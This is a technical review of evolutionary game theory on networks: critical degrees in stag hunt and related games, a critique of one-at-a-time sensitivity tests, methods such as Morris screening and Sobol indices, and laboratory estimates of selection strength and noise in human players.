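In the stag hunt with N = 100, their formulas for a single mutant type put a lone stag hunter's chance of taking over a population of hare hunters below 1/N if k is above 3.6. Hare hunters earn more than the stag-hunting mutants if k is above 4.4. Hare hunting is therefore stable from k = 5, while stag hunting is stable at every k from 3. In a small group of stag hunters, each has k/(k − 1) stag-hunting neighbours on average. At k = 4 this gives a stag hunter a total payoff of 13.3, compared with 12 for a hare hunter, but at k = 5 the stag hunter gets 12.5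 and the hare hunter 15.

With three strategies, they find:

- In a coordination game, only the strategy that earns the most against itself is stable below a critical degree. A group of mutants can then overturn an established convention that would be safe in a large unstructured population.
- In a version of rock-paper-scissors where paper earns more against itself than the others do against themselves, paper becomes stable if k is low enough. No single strategy is stable in the classical theory of this game.
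- In the hawk-dove-bourgeois game, individuals contest a resource. Hawks fight, doves retreat, and bourgeois players fight only for what they already own. Bourgeois is stable in the classical theory if fighting costs more than the resource is worth, but it loses its stability below a critical degree.

In rock-paper-scissors, when mutants are rare, paper earns more than scissors if k − 2 < (a − b)/(c − a), where a is paper's payoff against itself, b is scissors' payoff against itself, and c is scissors' payoff against paper. If a = 3, b = 0 and c = 4, this means k < 5.

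The hawk-dove-bourgeois result should be read with more caution. With the game's standard payoffs, Dubey and Chakraborty's formulas imply that bourgeois resists hawks alone, or doves alone, at every degree from 3 upwards. It can fail only when both are present, because a hawk takes the whole resource from a dove while a bourgeois player gets only three-quarters of it on average. This casts some doubt on their suggestion that small neighbourhoods let hawks avoid costly fights and doves avoid displacement by owners.

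All these critical degrees rely on weak selection and pair approximation. The approximation works best when k is much smaller than N, but the calculations extend to k = N − 1, so the low critical degrees in larger populations are more trustworthy than those near full connection. The critical degrees also assume birth-death updating and can't simply be applied to populations that follow another rule. In the stag hunt, for example, death-birth updating raises the degree at which hare hunters first resist takeover from 4 to 12 in a large population.

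## Sensitivity tests that vary one parameter and tests that vary several

Modellers usually test a result by choosing a baseline, changing one parameter and holding the rest fixed. These one-at-a-time tests take little computation and are easy to interpret, but they cannot reveal interactions, in which the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another. For example, in the stag hunt on a network, stag hunting can keep its lead when only the mean degree falls or only the mutation rate rises, but lose it when both change. Lim and Masuda's test of their trust game varies each of the five parameters in turn, so it is a good example of what the method can and cannot establish.

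### The trust game and its baseline

In the game with one investor and one trustee, the investor can stake 1. If the trustee is trustworthy, both gain r, a number between 0 and 1. If not, the trustee gains 1 and the investor loses 1. If the investor doesn't stake anything, both earn 0.

Players take both roles in turn, so a strategy specifies whether to invest and whether to be trustworthy. This gives four possible strategies. Prosocial players do both, selfish players do neither, and the other two types do only one.

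On a network, each player forms a group with its neighbours and also belongs to the groups its neighbours form. If every player has four neighbours, each belongs to five groups of five. In the robustness tests, three members of each group act as investors and two as trustees, and players add up their expected payoffs from all their groups. A second payoff parameter, w, determines how investments combine. The first investment counts as 1, the second as w, the third as w², and so on.

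In the baseline, each of the four strategies starts with an equal share of the players, who are placed at random on the lattice or on a network with hubs. Lim and Masuda simulated this for ten values of r from 0.55 to 1 and ten values of w from 0.2 to 2. For each of the 100 combinations, they ran 50 simulations of 5,000 generations on each kind of network and averaged the strategies' shares over the last 256 generations. They ran 10,000 simulations in total.

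### What the five changes showed

Lim and Masuda then changed the settings one at a time from their baseline values. The last column describes the range of payoffs under which prosocial players prosper.

| Setting | Change | Size of the change | Reported effect on the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share of prosocial players | 1/4 to 1/64 | 16-fold | Similar |
| Selection strength β | 10 to 0.1 | 100-fold | Narrower, then wider again below 0.1 |
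| Mutation rate μ | 0 to 0.01 | From none to some | Similar |
| Population size N | 1,024 to 256, and to 64 in a further test | 4-fold and 16-fold | Similar |
| Mean degree k | 4 to 12 | 3-fold | Narrower, especially with hubs |

Lim and Masuda conclude that order-of-magnitude changes in any of the five settings do not qualitatively change the outcome. For mean degree, this conclusion is too strong, because the tested value of 12 is only three times 4. If everyone were linked to everyone, all players would belong to the same groups, and an untrustworthy trustee would always earn more than a trustworthy one as long as r is below 1. Trustworthiness would then disappear, and so would investment. Lim and Masuda also prove that investment dies out in an infinite unstructured population. The outcome must therefore change somewhere between 12 neighbours and a full network.

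The claim is stronger for the contrast between the two kinds of network. Lim and Masuda calculate how large r must be for a prosocial player to earn more than a selfish one where clusters of the two types meet. On the lattice they consider a straight border between the clusters, and for hubs they consider two very large stars joined at their centres. With three-fifths of each large group acting as investors, their formulas give these thresholds:

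| w | Lattice | Linked hubs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

A higher w helps prosocial players on the lattice and hurts them at hubs. Neither formula contains β, μ or the starting shares, and population size matters only because the clusters must be large. This helps explain why the contrast between the lattice and hubs persisted when these four settings were changed. However, the simulations show an irregularity that the formulas do not. On the lattice with w above 1, prosocial players did worse near r = 0.85 than on either side of it.

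### Starting shares and starting positions

The test of initial frequencies only lowered the starting share of prosocial players. Lowering it is the right way to check whether they can still spread where they spread in the baseline. It doesn't show whether a larger starting share would let them spread where they failed in the baseline, so those failures may depend on the starting share.

Cutting the initial share of prosocial players 16-fold was also a milder test than it sounds. The other three strategies made up the difference, and one of them is trustworthy while another invests. The total share of trustworthy players therefore fell only from 50% to 34%, as did the share of investors. Starting with an almost entirely selfish population would be a harder test.

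Starting positions mattered a good deal. In a separate experiment on the networks with hubs, Lim and Masuda kept all four starting shares at 25% but gave the best-connected quarter of the positions to prosocial players. Prosocial players then ended up much more common, over a wider range of payoffs. Giving these positions to trustworthy players who don't invest helped prosocial players about as much, but didn't help the trustworthy players themselves. A random mixture of the two types on the hubs worked better than either alone.

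Lim and Masuda present this as an opportunity for intervention, because a one-off incentive for well-connected people might be enough to establish trust. The same finding also limits their claim that the outcome is robust to initial conditions, because the initial condition on a network includes each player's position, and the robustness test always placed players at random.

### What the other tests changed

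Because the effect of lowering β changes direction around 0.1, comparing β = 10 with a single, much smaller value could have shown no effect. Part of the widening below 0.1 may also be due to chance. At β = 0 payoffs have no influence, and prosocial players would average 25%, their starting share, at every combination of r and w.

Raising the mean degree from 4 to 12 changed more than the number of neighbours:

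- Groups grew from 5 to 13 members, with eight investors instead of three. At w = 2, three investments together count as 7, while eight count as 255.
- Each player belonged to 13 groups instead of 5. In a fully prosocial population with r = 0.8 and w = 1, a player's total payoff rises from 4.8 to 12.8. Larger payoff differences act like a higher β.

The narrower range at degree 12 could come from any of these changes. To isolate the effect of the number of neighbours, one could keep the groups at five members and average payoffs over them.

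Without mutation, each population eventually settles on one strategy, so the simulations also don't measure a long-run distribution. An average prosocial share of 30% after 5,000 generations could mean that 15 of the 50 populations became entirely prosocial, or that all 50 were still mixed. If every population has settled and about half are prosocial, the standard error of the average is 7 percentage points, so small effects would be hard to detect.

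With μ = 0.01, by contrast, the long-run distribution doesn't depend on the initial frequencies. The mutation test therefore compares two different kinds of quantity. Their similarity is reassuring, but 5,000 generations may be too few for the effect of those frequencies to disappear.

### Why the effects don't add up

None of these tests changed two settings at once. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, define an interaction as a case where changing two inputs has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. The long-run share of stag hunters under rare mutation, 1/(1 + exp(−β(N − 14)/2)), gives a simple example:

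| | β = 0.01 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **N = 14** | 50% | 50% |
| **N = 100** | 61% | Almost 100% |

From the baseline in the top left, raising N adds 11 percentage points to the share of stag hunters and raising β adds nothing. Raising both adds 50 points, although a one-at-a-time test would suggest 11. Such a test would also suggest that selection strength is irrelevant, which is true only at N = 14. Raising β lowers the share of stag hunters when N is below 14 and increases it when N is above 14.

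Choosing a different baseline doesn't solve the problem in general. With a baseline of N = 100, a test would detect the effect of β but would miss that the effect changes sign in small populations.

The outcome measure determines whether the interaction matters. If a study of an unstructured population reports only which strategy leads, and the theorem of Antal and colleagues applies, a one-at-a-time test that varies N widely enough will find the change in leading strategy at N = 14, but this is not guaranteed on a network.

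### When mean degree and mutation rate interact

Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, examined cooperation when individuals often change strategy for reasons unrelated to payoffs. They used the pairwise comparison rule with payoffs summed over neighbours. They found that a higher mean degree makes cooperation easier on every network when random changes are frequent and selection is weak. When random changes are rare, a lower mean degree helps instead, except on networks where everyone has a similar number of neighbours.

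The first result is easiest to explain using the stag hunt on a large network where everyone has k neighbours. A strategy can spread only along a link between a stag hunter and a hare hunter, where the stag hunter earns 0 and the hare hunter earns 6. If random changes are very frequent, each player's other k − 1 neighbours are an even mixture of both types. Each of these neighbours gives a stag hunter 5 on average and a hare hunter 4.5. The stag hunter's total is therefore 5(k − 1), and the hare hunter's is 4.5(k − 1) + 6. Each additional neighbour reduces the stag hunter's disadvantage by half a point, so stag hunting leads only if k is above 13.

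If random changes are rare, neighbours tend to resemble each other. Over the long run, a stag hunter at such a link has on average 0.5 more stag-hunting neighbours than an even mixture would give, and a hare hunter has 0.5 fewer. This adds 5 to the stag hunter's payoff and subtracts 1.5 from the hare hunter's. The stag hunter's payoff is then higher by k/2, so stag hunting leads at every k.

| | Stag hunter's payoff | Hare hunter's payoff | More common |
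|---|---|---|---|
| k = 20, rare random changes | 100 | 90 | Stag |
| k = 4, rare random changes | 20 | 18 | Stag |
| k = 20, very frequent random changes | 95 | 91.5 | Stag |
| k = 4, very frequent random changes | 15 | 19.5 | Hare |

Suppose a modeller starts from k = 20 and rare mutation. Stag hunting stays ahead if the modeller either lowers k to 4 or raises the mutation rate, but hare hunting leads if both change. Varying one parameter at a time would therefore make the ranking seem more robust than it is.

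When the calculation is extended to intermediate mutation rates on a large random network with k = 4, the leading strategy changes at a rate of about 0.11, so the reversal doesn't require extreme rates. Frequent mutation keeps the two strategies close to an even split, so the lead is small on either side of this point.

For any symmetric game in which a lone defector earns more than the cooperator it meets, Mittal and colleagues' condition for cooperation on such networks is

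(a − d)/(c − b) > (k + 1)/(k − 1).

The left-hand side is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, divided by a defector's advantage over a cooperator when the two meet. This ratio must exceed 1.67 at k = 4 but only 1.18 at k = 12. On networks with hubs, k becomes the average of the mean degree and the average number of neighbours that a player's neighbours have. If these are 4 and 12, the network behaves like one in which everyone has 8 neighbours.

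Selection strength also interacts with the mutation rate. In Mittal and colleagues' simulations on networks with hubs, stronger selection helped cooperation when mutation was rare and hindered it when mutation was frequent. The condition for cooperation also varied more with the exact mutation rate when mutation was rare. A modeller who starts from μ = 0, as Lim and Masuda do, therefore has reason to test several small rates.

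Such interactions can also arise without a network. In Nowak's simulations of repeated games, a higher mutation rate shortened cooperative periods in a population of 100. In populations of 500 and 1,000, it left their length about the same or increased it, until the mutation rate passed a threshold. Nowak explains that cooperation usually ends when chance makes reciprocators too lenient towards defectors. In a large population, mutation can maintain a mixture of strategies that slows this process. Testing the mutation rate in a small population, which takes less computation, would thus give the wrong sign for its effect in a large one.

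### How much of the parameter space a test covers

The possible values of five parameters form a five-dimensional space. Rescaling each range to run from 0 to 1 turns this space into a cube, and a baseline in the middle of every range is the cube's centre. In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, Saltelli and Annoni (2010) use this cube to argue geometrically against tests that vary one parameter at a time.

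Moving one parameter from the centre to the end of its range leads to the middle of a face, at a distance of one half. All one-at-a-time tests therefore lie inside the ball of radius one half that just fits into the cube. The corners, where all parameters are at the ends of their ranges, lie outside it. The more dimensions there are, the smaller the share of the cube that the ball fills:

| Number of parameters | Share of the cube inside the ball |
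|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

With five parameters, 84% of the combinations are further from the baseline than any one-at-a-time test can reach. The tests also cover very little of the remaining 16%, because they lie only on five lines through the baseline.

The argument identifies the region that the tests miss, but it doesn't show that the outcome is different there. If the effects of the parameters are additive, one-at-a-time tests are sufficient however small the ball is. Every design also leaves almost all of the cube untested, because the number of simulations is finite. A design should therefore be judged by whether it can detect interactions where they are plausible.

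The volumes also depend on the scale used for each parameter. If a mutation rate ranges from 0.0001 to 0.1, 99% of the range lies above 0.001 on a linear scale, but only two-thirds does on a logarithmic scale. A logarithmic scale is usually more sensible for the mutation rate, selection strength and population size, because they can vary by orders of magnitude.

One-at-a-time tests are nevertheless common. In the version of their paper published in 2019, Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers on sensitivity analysis from 19 fields and found that 42% failed to explore the space of inputs properly. The preprint lists several reasons why modellers prefer to change one input at a time:

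- They can attribute any change in the result to that input.
- They trust the baseline and don't want to move far from it.
- The model is less likely to crash.
- Varying everything together may produce an inconveniently wide range of results.

The first is a real advantage, and a one-at-a-time test can be a sensible start. The crashes are arguably a reason to vary more inputs, because doing so usually uncovers errors in the program, according to Saltelli and colleagues.

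### Grids and Latin hypercubes

A factorial grid tests every combination of the selected parameter values. With five parameters, two values each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and ten values each give 100,000. The interaction between two parameters can be calculated from two values of each. It is the result with both parameters changed, minus the two results with only one changed, plus the baseline. For N and β in the stag hunt, the interaction is 100 − 61 − 50 + 50 = 39 percentage points.

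A modeller who cares only about interactions between pairs of settings can use half of the 32 combinations: the baseline, the ten with two settings changed and the five with four changed. These 16 combinations separate the effects of the five settings and their ten pairwise interactions, as long as interactions among three or more settings are negligible.

This would have been feasible for the trust game. With five values each of r and w instead of ten, 50 runs per combination and both kinds of network, the 16 settings require 40,000 simulations, compared with 60,000 for the baseline and the five changes on the full payoff grid. The smaller grid would show in less detail how the outcome depends on payoffs.

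But two values per parameter cannot show whether an effect first falls and then rises, as the effect of β did in the trust game. Latin hypercube sampling tests more values across each parameter's range. To draw 100 combinations, one divides every range into 100 equal intervals, picks a random value from each interval, and combines the values of different parameters at random, using each value once. The number of simulations doesn't grow with the number of parameters, although more parameters leave larger gaps between the tested combinations.

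Some combinations drawn may be impossible, such as a mean degree of k = 30 in a population of N = 20. One can discard these cases or draw k as a fraction of N − 1. With the second option, changing N also changes the number of neighbours, which affects how the results should be interpreted.

### Morris screening

The Morris method changes one parameter at a time from many baselines. It starts at a random combination of parameter values, changes one parameter, then keeps that change while changing the next, until each has changed once. With five parameters, this takes six combinations and gives one effect per parameter. Ten random starts take 60 combinations and give ten effects per parameter.

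For each parameter, the modeller looks at the average size of these effects, ignoring their sign, and at how much they vary. In the stag hunt, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers the share of stag hunters by 38 percentage points at N = 8 and raises it by 38 at N = 20. The method ignores sign because these two effects would otherwise average to zero. The difference between them shows that the effect of β is not constant.

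In the Morris method, a parameter's effect can vary widely because the parameter interacts with others or because its own relationship with the outcome is curved, and the method cannot distinguish the two. It can therefore reveal possible interactions without identifying them, which makes it useful for deciding which parameters deserve a more computationally demanding analysis. *SSRCA* (2025), which compares sensitivity methods for simulations of individual agents, less accurately describes the method as ignoring interactions. Saltelli and colleagues and OpenMOLE's *Sensitivity analysis*, a guide to software for simulation experiments, both classify it as a global method because it samples effects throughout the parameter space.

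### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide up the variance of the outcome measure when all parameters vary independently over their ranges. Let F be the outcome measure, V a variance and E an average. The first-order index of parameter i is

S_i = V(E[F | parameter i]) / V(F).

To obtain the numerator, one fixes parameter i, averages the outcome over all the others, and asks how much this average changes with i. The total-order index also includes every interaction that involves i:

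T_i = 1 − V(E[F | all parameters except i]) / V(F).

The difference between the two is the contribution of interactions. The following grid for the stag hunt, with all four combinations equally likely, is small enough to work out by hand:

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **N = 8** | 42.6% | 4.7% | 23.6% |
| **N = 20** | 57.4% | 95.3% | 76.4% |
| **Average** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

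The average is 50% at both values of β, so the first-order index of β is zero. The averages for the two population sizes differ, and this difference accounts for 66% of the variance. The remaining 34% comes from the interaction between β and N, which makes the total-order index 0.34 for β and 1 for N. Someone using only first-order indices would wrongly conclude that selection strength doesn't matter.

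When the parameters have continuous ranges, one has to estimate the indices from simulations. A common scheme needs n(d + 2) parameter combinations, where d is the number of parameters and n is often several hundred or more. For five parameters and n = 512, this scheme needs 3,584 combinations, while a one-at-a-time test that changes each parameter once needs six.

Mengesha, Sun and Roy (2025), in *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms*, used exactly this number, with three runs of 200 individuals for each combination. Individuals in their model can change which game they play, and one outcome measure is how far one player's gain is the other's loss. The indices for this measure were:

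| Parameter | First-order | Total-order |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization of payoffs | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Preference for links to people with similar incomes | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Rationality of choices | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Risk aversion | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Loss aversion | 0.03 | 0.59 |

If the indices are taken at face value, four of the five parameters have almost no effect on their own but interact strongly. But for the players' recent income, payoff normalization alone explained 93% of the variance, and no other parameter had a total-order index above 0.06. The same simulations can show strong interactions for one outcome measure and almost none for another.

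Chance may account for part of the first result. The usual estimate of a total-order index compares simulations that differ in one parameter, and it includes any random difference between their results in that parameter's effect. If random differences between runs made up half of the variance, a parameter with no effect would get a total-order index of about 0.5. Three runs per combination reduce this noise but don't remove it. Mengesha and colleagues also applied PAWN, a method that compares whole distributions of outcomes, and got values of only 0.04 to 0.09 for the same four parameters. The two scales are not directly comparable, but more runs per combination would show how much of the apparent interaction is real.

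Van Giel, Jaspaert and colleagues (2026), in *Modification speed and radius of higher-order interactions alter the oscillatory dynamics*, simulated three species that compete as in rock-paper-scissors, with one species changing the competition between the other two. They analysed positive and negative strengths of this influence separately, because strengthening competition is a very different change from weakening or reversing it, and opposite effects could cancel in a combined average. To account for chance, they repeated the entire Sobol analysis 100 times and measured how much each index varied from one set of simulations to the next. Their outcome measure was the mean abundance of each species, so they needed a separate method to study how strongly the populations oscillate.

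### What the indices depend on

Sobol indices depend on the chosen parameter ranges as much as on the model. If the population sizes in the small grid are 20 and 32 instead of 8 and 20, with the same formula, the first-order index of β rises from zero to 0.91 and that of N falls from 0.66 to 0.07. Stag hunting now leads at both population sizes, so a higher β always helps it. A ranking of parameters by importance therefore means little unless the study justifies its ranges.

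Whether parameters interact also depends on how the modeller defines them. In the stag hunt, a modeller who varied the product β(N − 14) would find that it alone determines the outcome, with no interaction. Where theory suggests such a combination, as it does for βN and Nμ in many of these models, using it can make the results much easier to interpret.

The indices are also limited as a measure of robustness because they divide up the variance without showing how large it is. With β between 0.01 and 0.02 and N between 20 and 32, the share of stag hunters stays between 50.7% and 54.5%, which is robust by most standards. The indices would still attribute all of this small variation to β, N and their interaction. *SSRCA* points out that Sobol indices also average over the entire parameter space and so don't identify the patterns within it. In the stag hunt, they would not show that the leader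 changes at 14 hunters.

Saltelli and colleagues distinguish sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs responsible for the uncertainty in a prediction, from uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. Testing whether an outcome stays within a given tolerance is uncertainty analysis, and random sampling does this more directly than Sobol indices do. If a modeller draws 300 independent combinations from the chosen ranges and the same strategy clearly leads in all of them, the modeller can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than 1% of the parameter space. Those exceptions could still include the combination that describes a particular real population, so it is worth testing any combination of theoretical interest, such as few neighbours together with frequent mutation.

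## Experiments with human players

A sensitivity analysis needs a plausible range for each parameter. Laboratory experiments with people provide estimates of selection strength β and mutation rate μ, and can test whether the initial frequencies or the number of neighbours change the outcome. The estimates of both β and μ are well above the values at which the simplest formulas hold. The experiments also cast doubt on the copying rule, because players often respond to their neighbours' actions rather than their neighbours' earnings.

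### Starting points

In some games, small initial differences decide the outcome. In *Adaptive behavior and coordination failure*, Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997) studied a coordination game, often called the "continental divide" game, with several equilibria, some better for everyone than others. They tested whether groups that start on different sides of a predicted dividing line move towards different equilibria. The line comes from fictitious play, a learning model in which players choose the best reply to the average of past choices. In the stag hunt, such players would hunt stag once stag made up more than 3/7 of past choices, the same threshold as under the replicator equation. Van Huyck and colleagues report that the equilibrium players reached was sensitive to small differences in initial conditions, as predicted, and that some groups failed to coordinate on a good one.

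Initial frequencies matter less if a few deviations are enough to leave an equilibrium. In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) ran 12 sessions, each with 20 players and 200 rounds. Players chose between a and b and earned more when more of the others made the same choice. One camp preferred everyone to choose a, and the other preferred everyone to choose b. The three treatments differed in payoffs and in camp sizes, which were 11 and 9, 12 and 8, and 15 and 5.

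All four sessions with camps of 11 and 9 began close to an equilibrium in which each camp chooses its own favourite. Players who always chose the best reply to the previous round would have stayed there. But only three deviations are needed to leave this equilibrium, compared with nine to leave the one in which everyone chooses b. Play crossed between basins of attraction 5 to 27 times in each session and eventually converged on b.

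### Measured selection strength

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, estimated selection strength β and mutation rate μ from the choices of 400 students. Each group of 16 played a prisoner's dilemma for 25 rounds on a small lattice with four neighbours per player. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator nothing. Players kept the same neighbours in fifteen groups and had new ones every round in the other ten. Cooperation started at about 70% in both treatments and then declined, with no significant difference between them.

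To estimate β, Traulsen and colleagues compared each player in the fixed-neighbour groups with the best-paid neighbour who had made the opposite choice. They then fitted the formula of the pairwise comparison rule to how often players switched. The result was β = 1.20 ± 0.25 per euro, which implies:

| Neighbour's payoff advantage | Probability of switching |
|---|---|
| €0.40 | 62% |
| €1.00 | 77% |
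| €1.60 | 87% |

This β applies to payoffs summed over four neighbours; with averaged payoffs it would be 4.8 per euro. It is more useful when multiplied by a typical payoff difference. A player gains €0.40 per round by defecting instead of cooperating, so the product is 0.48, or about 8 when also multiplied by the group size of 16. Weak-selection formulas hold only when this last number is small, which it is not here, but copying is also far from the strong-selection limit.

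Separate fits for cooperators and defectors show another departure from the model. At equal payoffs, cooperators switched with a probability of about 53% and defectors with a probability of about 31%. The theorem that β cannot change the ranking of two strategies holds only if a strategy affects copying solely through its payoff, so it would not apply to these players even without a network.

Some outcome measures do not depend on selection strength β, so they cannot be used to estimate it. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014) reports five treatments with 66 to 72 players each, in which the reward for winning ranged from 1.1 to 100. Players' average shares of rock, paper and scissors stayed within about four percentage points of one third. The three actions are interchangeable in this game, so the models predict one third each at any β. Individual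 players varied much more, with shares of rock ranging from 11% to 68%.

### Measured exploration

Traulsen and colleagues counted a player's switch as spontaneous when all four neighbours had made the same choice as the player, because there was then no different choice to copy. Cooperators in this position switched 28% of the time and defectors 25%, although the figure for cooperators comes from only 45 cases, compared with 1,400 for defectors.

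In the model, a mutant adopts either strategy with equal probability, so half of all mutations leave its behaviour unchanged, and μ is twice these switching rates. A switching rate of 25% therefore corresponds to μ = 0.5. For 16 players, the rare-mutation limit is reliable only up to about μ = 0.023, less than a twentieth of that value.

Such frequent exploration also affects the estimate of β, which was fitted as if every switch were a response to payoffs. If players made half of their decisions at random, β would have to be about 2.4 for the other half to produce the same response to small payoff differences.

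Traulsen and colleagues also fitted a model in which players either copy the neighbour with the highest payoff or choose at random. The probability of a random choice fell by about 4% per round, from 76% in the first round to 30% in the last, so no single mutation rate μ describes the whole experiment.

*The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* (2023) observes that much of the theory has concentrated on low mutation rates. The laboratory estimates are a reason to test high rates, but only in models where mutation represents the same process as in the experiments. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, a 2026 simulation study with the same title as the critique discussed under mutation rate, simulated offers fit experimental data less well at a mutation rate of 0.1 than at lower rates. This result and the laboratory estimates can both be right, because mutation in that model changes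 what offspring inherit, whereas students in the laboratory changed their minds between rounds.

### Copying success or reacting to behaviour

The estimate of β assumes that players respond to payoffs. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) tested this by reanalysing the data from the 400 students. About 75% of choices matched the best-paid neighbour's previous choice. But that neighbour was almost always a defector, so anyone who defected, for whatever reason, appeared to be copying the best-paid neighbour.

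Grujić and colleagues therefore kept each player's choices and randomly reassigned the neighbours 10,000 times. Players could not have copied neighbours assigned after the experiment, yet the match was only slightly lower than in the real data. The difference was statistically significant, so players may have copied successful neighbours to some extent, but copying explains few of their choices.

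A rule called moody conditional cooperation describes the data differently. When many of their neighbours had cooperated, players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again, while players who had just defected were less likely to cooperate, as if taking advantage of their neighbours. The pattern was the same whether neighbours were fixed or changing.

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports similar results among 1,229 players in schools across Aragon, Spain. The players could see their neighbours' payoffs, but the largest payoff difference they saw did not help predict their next choice. The influence of neighbours' behaviour was less clear after a player defected than after a player cooperated.

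If people follow such a rule, the model has no β, so testing whether the prediction holds for them requires changing the rule rather than varying β. Grujić and colleagues did this in simulations, using three rules fitted to the students' behaviour: copying the best-paid neighbour with some random choices, copying with a probability that depends on payoffs, and moody conditional cooperation. Cooperation was no more common on a lattice than among changing neighbours under any of these rules, even in much larger populations. The lattice increased cooperation only when players always copied the best-paid neighbour and made no random choices.

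### Do costly mistakes happen less often?

The equilibrium that mutation selects can depend on whether people deviate more often in some states than in others. Mäs and Nax (2016, *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*) tested this with experimental data that Mäs and Helbing (2020, *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*) describe in detail. Players in 13 groups of 20 chose red or blue in each of 150 rounds. They earned 1 unit for each of their four neighbours who chose the same colour, and a bonus of 1 or 3 units for choosing their assigned favourite colour. They saw their neighbours' choices but not what those neighbours earned, so they could not copy the more successful ones.

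Players chose the best reply to the previous round in 96% of decisions, and they made mistakes less often when they stood to lose more. The estimate was β = 1.5 per unit, in a formula that compares a player's expected earnings from each colour rather than the earnings of two players. This implies that players make a mistake that loses them 1 unit about 18% of the time, and one that loses them 3 units about 1% of the time.

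These rare deviations decided the outcome in some groups. In the first network, each player had two neighbours with the same favourite and two with the other. If everyone chooses their favourite and the bonus is 1, a player whose favourite is blue expects to earn 3 units from blue and 2 from red. If one blue neighbour then switches to red, red gives 3 and blue gives 2, so the player also switches and the change can spread around the ring. With a bonus of 3, blue still gives 4 after the neighbour's switch, against 3 for red, so the player stays with blue and the change stops.

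Simulations with β = 1.5 predicted that groups would agree on one colour if the bonus was 1 and stay divided if it was 3. All three groups in each treatment behaved as predicted. Without deviations, the model would have predicted division in both treatments.

The same β failed on a network where each player's four neighbours all favoured the other colour. On this network, if everyone chooses the best reply to the previous round, everyone changes colour every round. For a bonus of 1, the model predicted that players would keep alternating throughout the experiment, but they soon agreed on a colour. They could see that their neighbours were alternating, so they had good reason to stop choosing the best reply to the previous round. Mäs and Helbing conclude that adding random noise does not necessarily fix a wrong model of behaviour.

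Lim and Neary found best replies in over 92% of decisions, but a different pattern in the rest:

- Players deviated mostly towards their own camp's favourite. With camps of 11 and 9, when a was the best reply, players who preferred b deviated 21% of the time and the others 2%.
- They deviated repeatedly. In the same treatment, the chance of a deviation was 53% after a previous one and 3% otherwise.
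- They deviated less often as the session went on.

Some players said afterwards that they had deviated to signal they were unhappy with the current state. By contrast, Mäs and Nax saw little clustering of deviations in time, perhaps because their players could directly influence only four neighbours.

Lim and Neary also conclude that deviations did not depend on the payoff lost by deviating in the way that the formula used by Mäs and Helbing requires. Deviations became rarer when the best reply paid more, but the payoff from deviating had no clear effect. This evidence is weakened by the fact that one payoff rises as the other falls. For a player who prefers a in the 11-and-9 treatment, a rise from 9 to 19 in the number of others choosing a increases the payoff of a from 0.27 to 0.57 and reduces that of b from 0.23 to zero. People who deviate less when they would lose more by it would therefore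 also deviate less when the best reply pays more. The analysis can separate the two effects only by pooling players with different preferences and best replies.

In the treatment with camps of 15 and 5, the long-run prediction depends on the type of noise. Everyone is predicted to choose a if all deviations are equally likely, but b if deviations that lose more payoff are rarer or if players deviate only towards their favourite. Play converged on a, although the players' deviations were clearly not all equally likely. A likely reason is that 15 of the 20 players preferred a, and 200 rounds may be too few for the long-run prediction to apply.

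### Noise that changes with the game

An estimate of β from one experiment may not apply to another, even after converting the units. In the colour experiment, a unit was worth two Swiss francs, but only three of the 150 rounds counted for payment. The expected value of a unit was therefore 0.04 francs, which makes β about 37 per franc, compared with 1.2 per euro among the 400 students. This comparison is rough because the two formulas compare different payoffs, but the gap suggests that players respond more to the payoff numbers they see than to their value in money.

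*Coordination with Cognitive Noise* (Frydman and Nunnari, 2025) supports the idea that noise depends on context. In its experiment, people coordinated more often when the payoffs of their games came from a narrower range. Frydman and Nunnari explain this by limited attention, which people adapt to the range of payoffs they expect. They attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to the resulting imprecision. A modeller who widens the range of payoffs but keeps β fixed may therefore miss a change in behaviour.

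Estimates may carry over better between similar games. Goeree and Holt estimated noise in two-player games where payoffs depend on the lowest effort anyone makes, then used that estimate to predict play in three-player games. Raising the cost of effort reduced effort, as their noise model implies, even though it did not change the set of equilibria.

### The number of neighbours

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, tested the rule that cooperation requires a benefit-to-cost ratio greater than the number of neighbours. Each round, players arranged in a ring chose whether to pay a cost per neighbour to give each neighbour a benefit. In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds with two neighbours and a ratio of 6. Cooperation remained high when neighbours stayed the same and declined when players changed places every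 round.

The second experiment had 1,163 online participants and lasted 15 rounds. It combined benefit-to-cost ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with two, four and six neighbours, with four sessions of about 24 people for each of the nine combinations. In the second half of the game, cooperation was stable where the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours and kept falling in the other combinations. This difference remained after Rand and colleagues controlled for the ratio, so a high ratio alone does not explain it. Shuffling the players in the three favourable combinations again caused cooperation to decline.

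A ratio equal to the number of neighbours was not enough, which fits the more exact threshold for finite populations. For 24 players, this threshold is 2.2 with two neighbours, 5.5 with four and 11 with six, and the ratio exceeds it only in the same three combinations. However, cooperation did not rise steadily with the distance from the threshold. At a ratio of 6, cooperation in the final round was higher with four neighbours than with two, though with four sessions each this may be chance.

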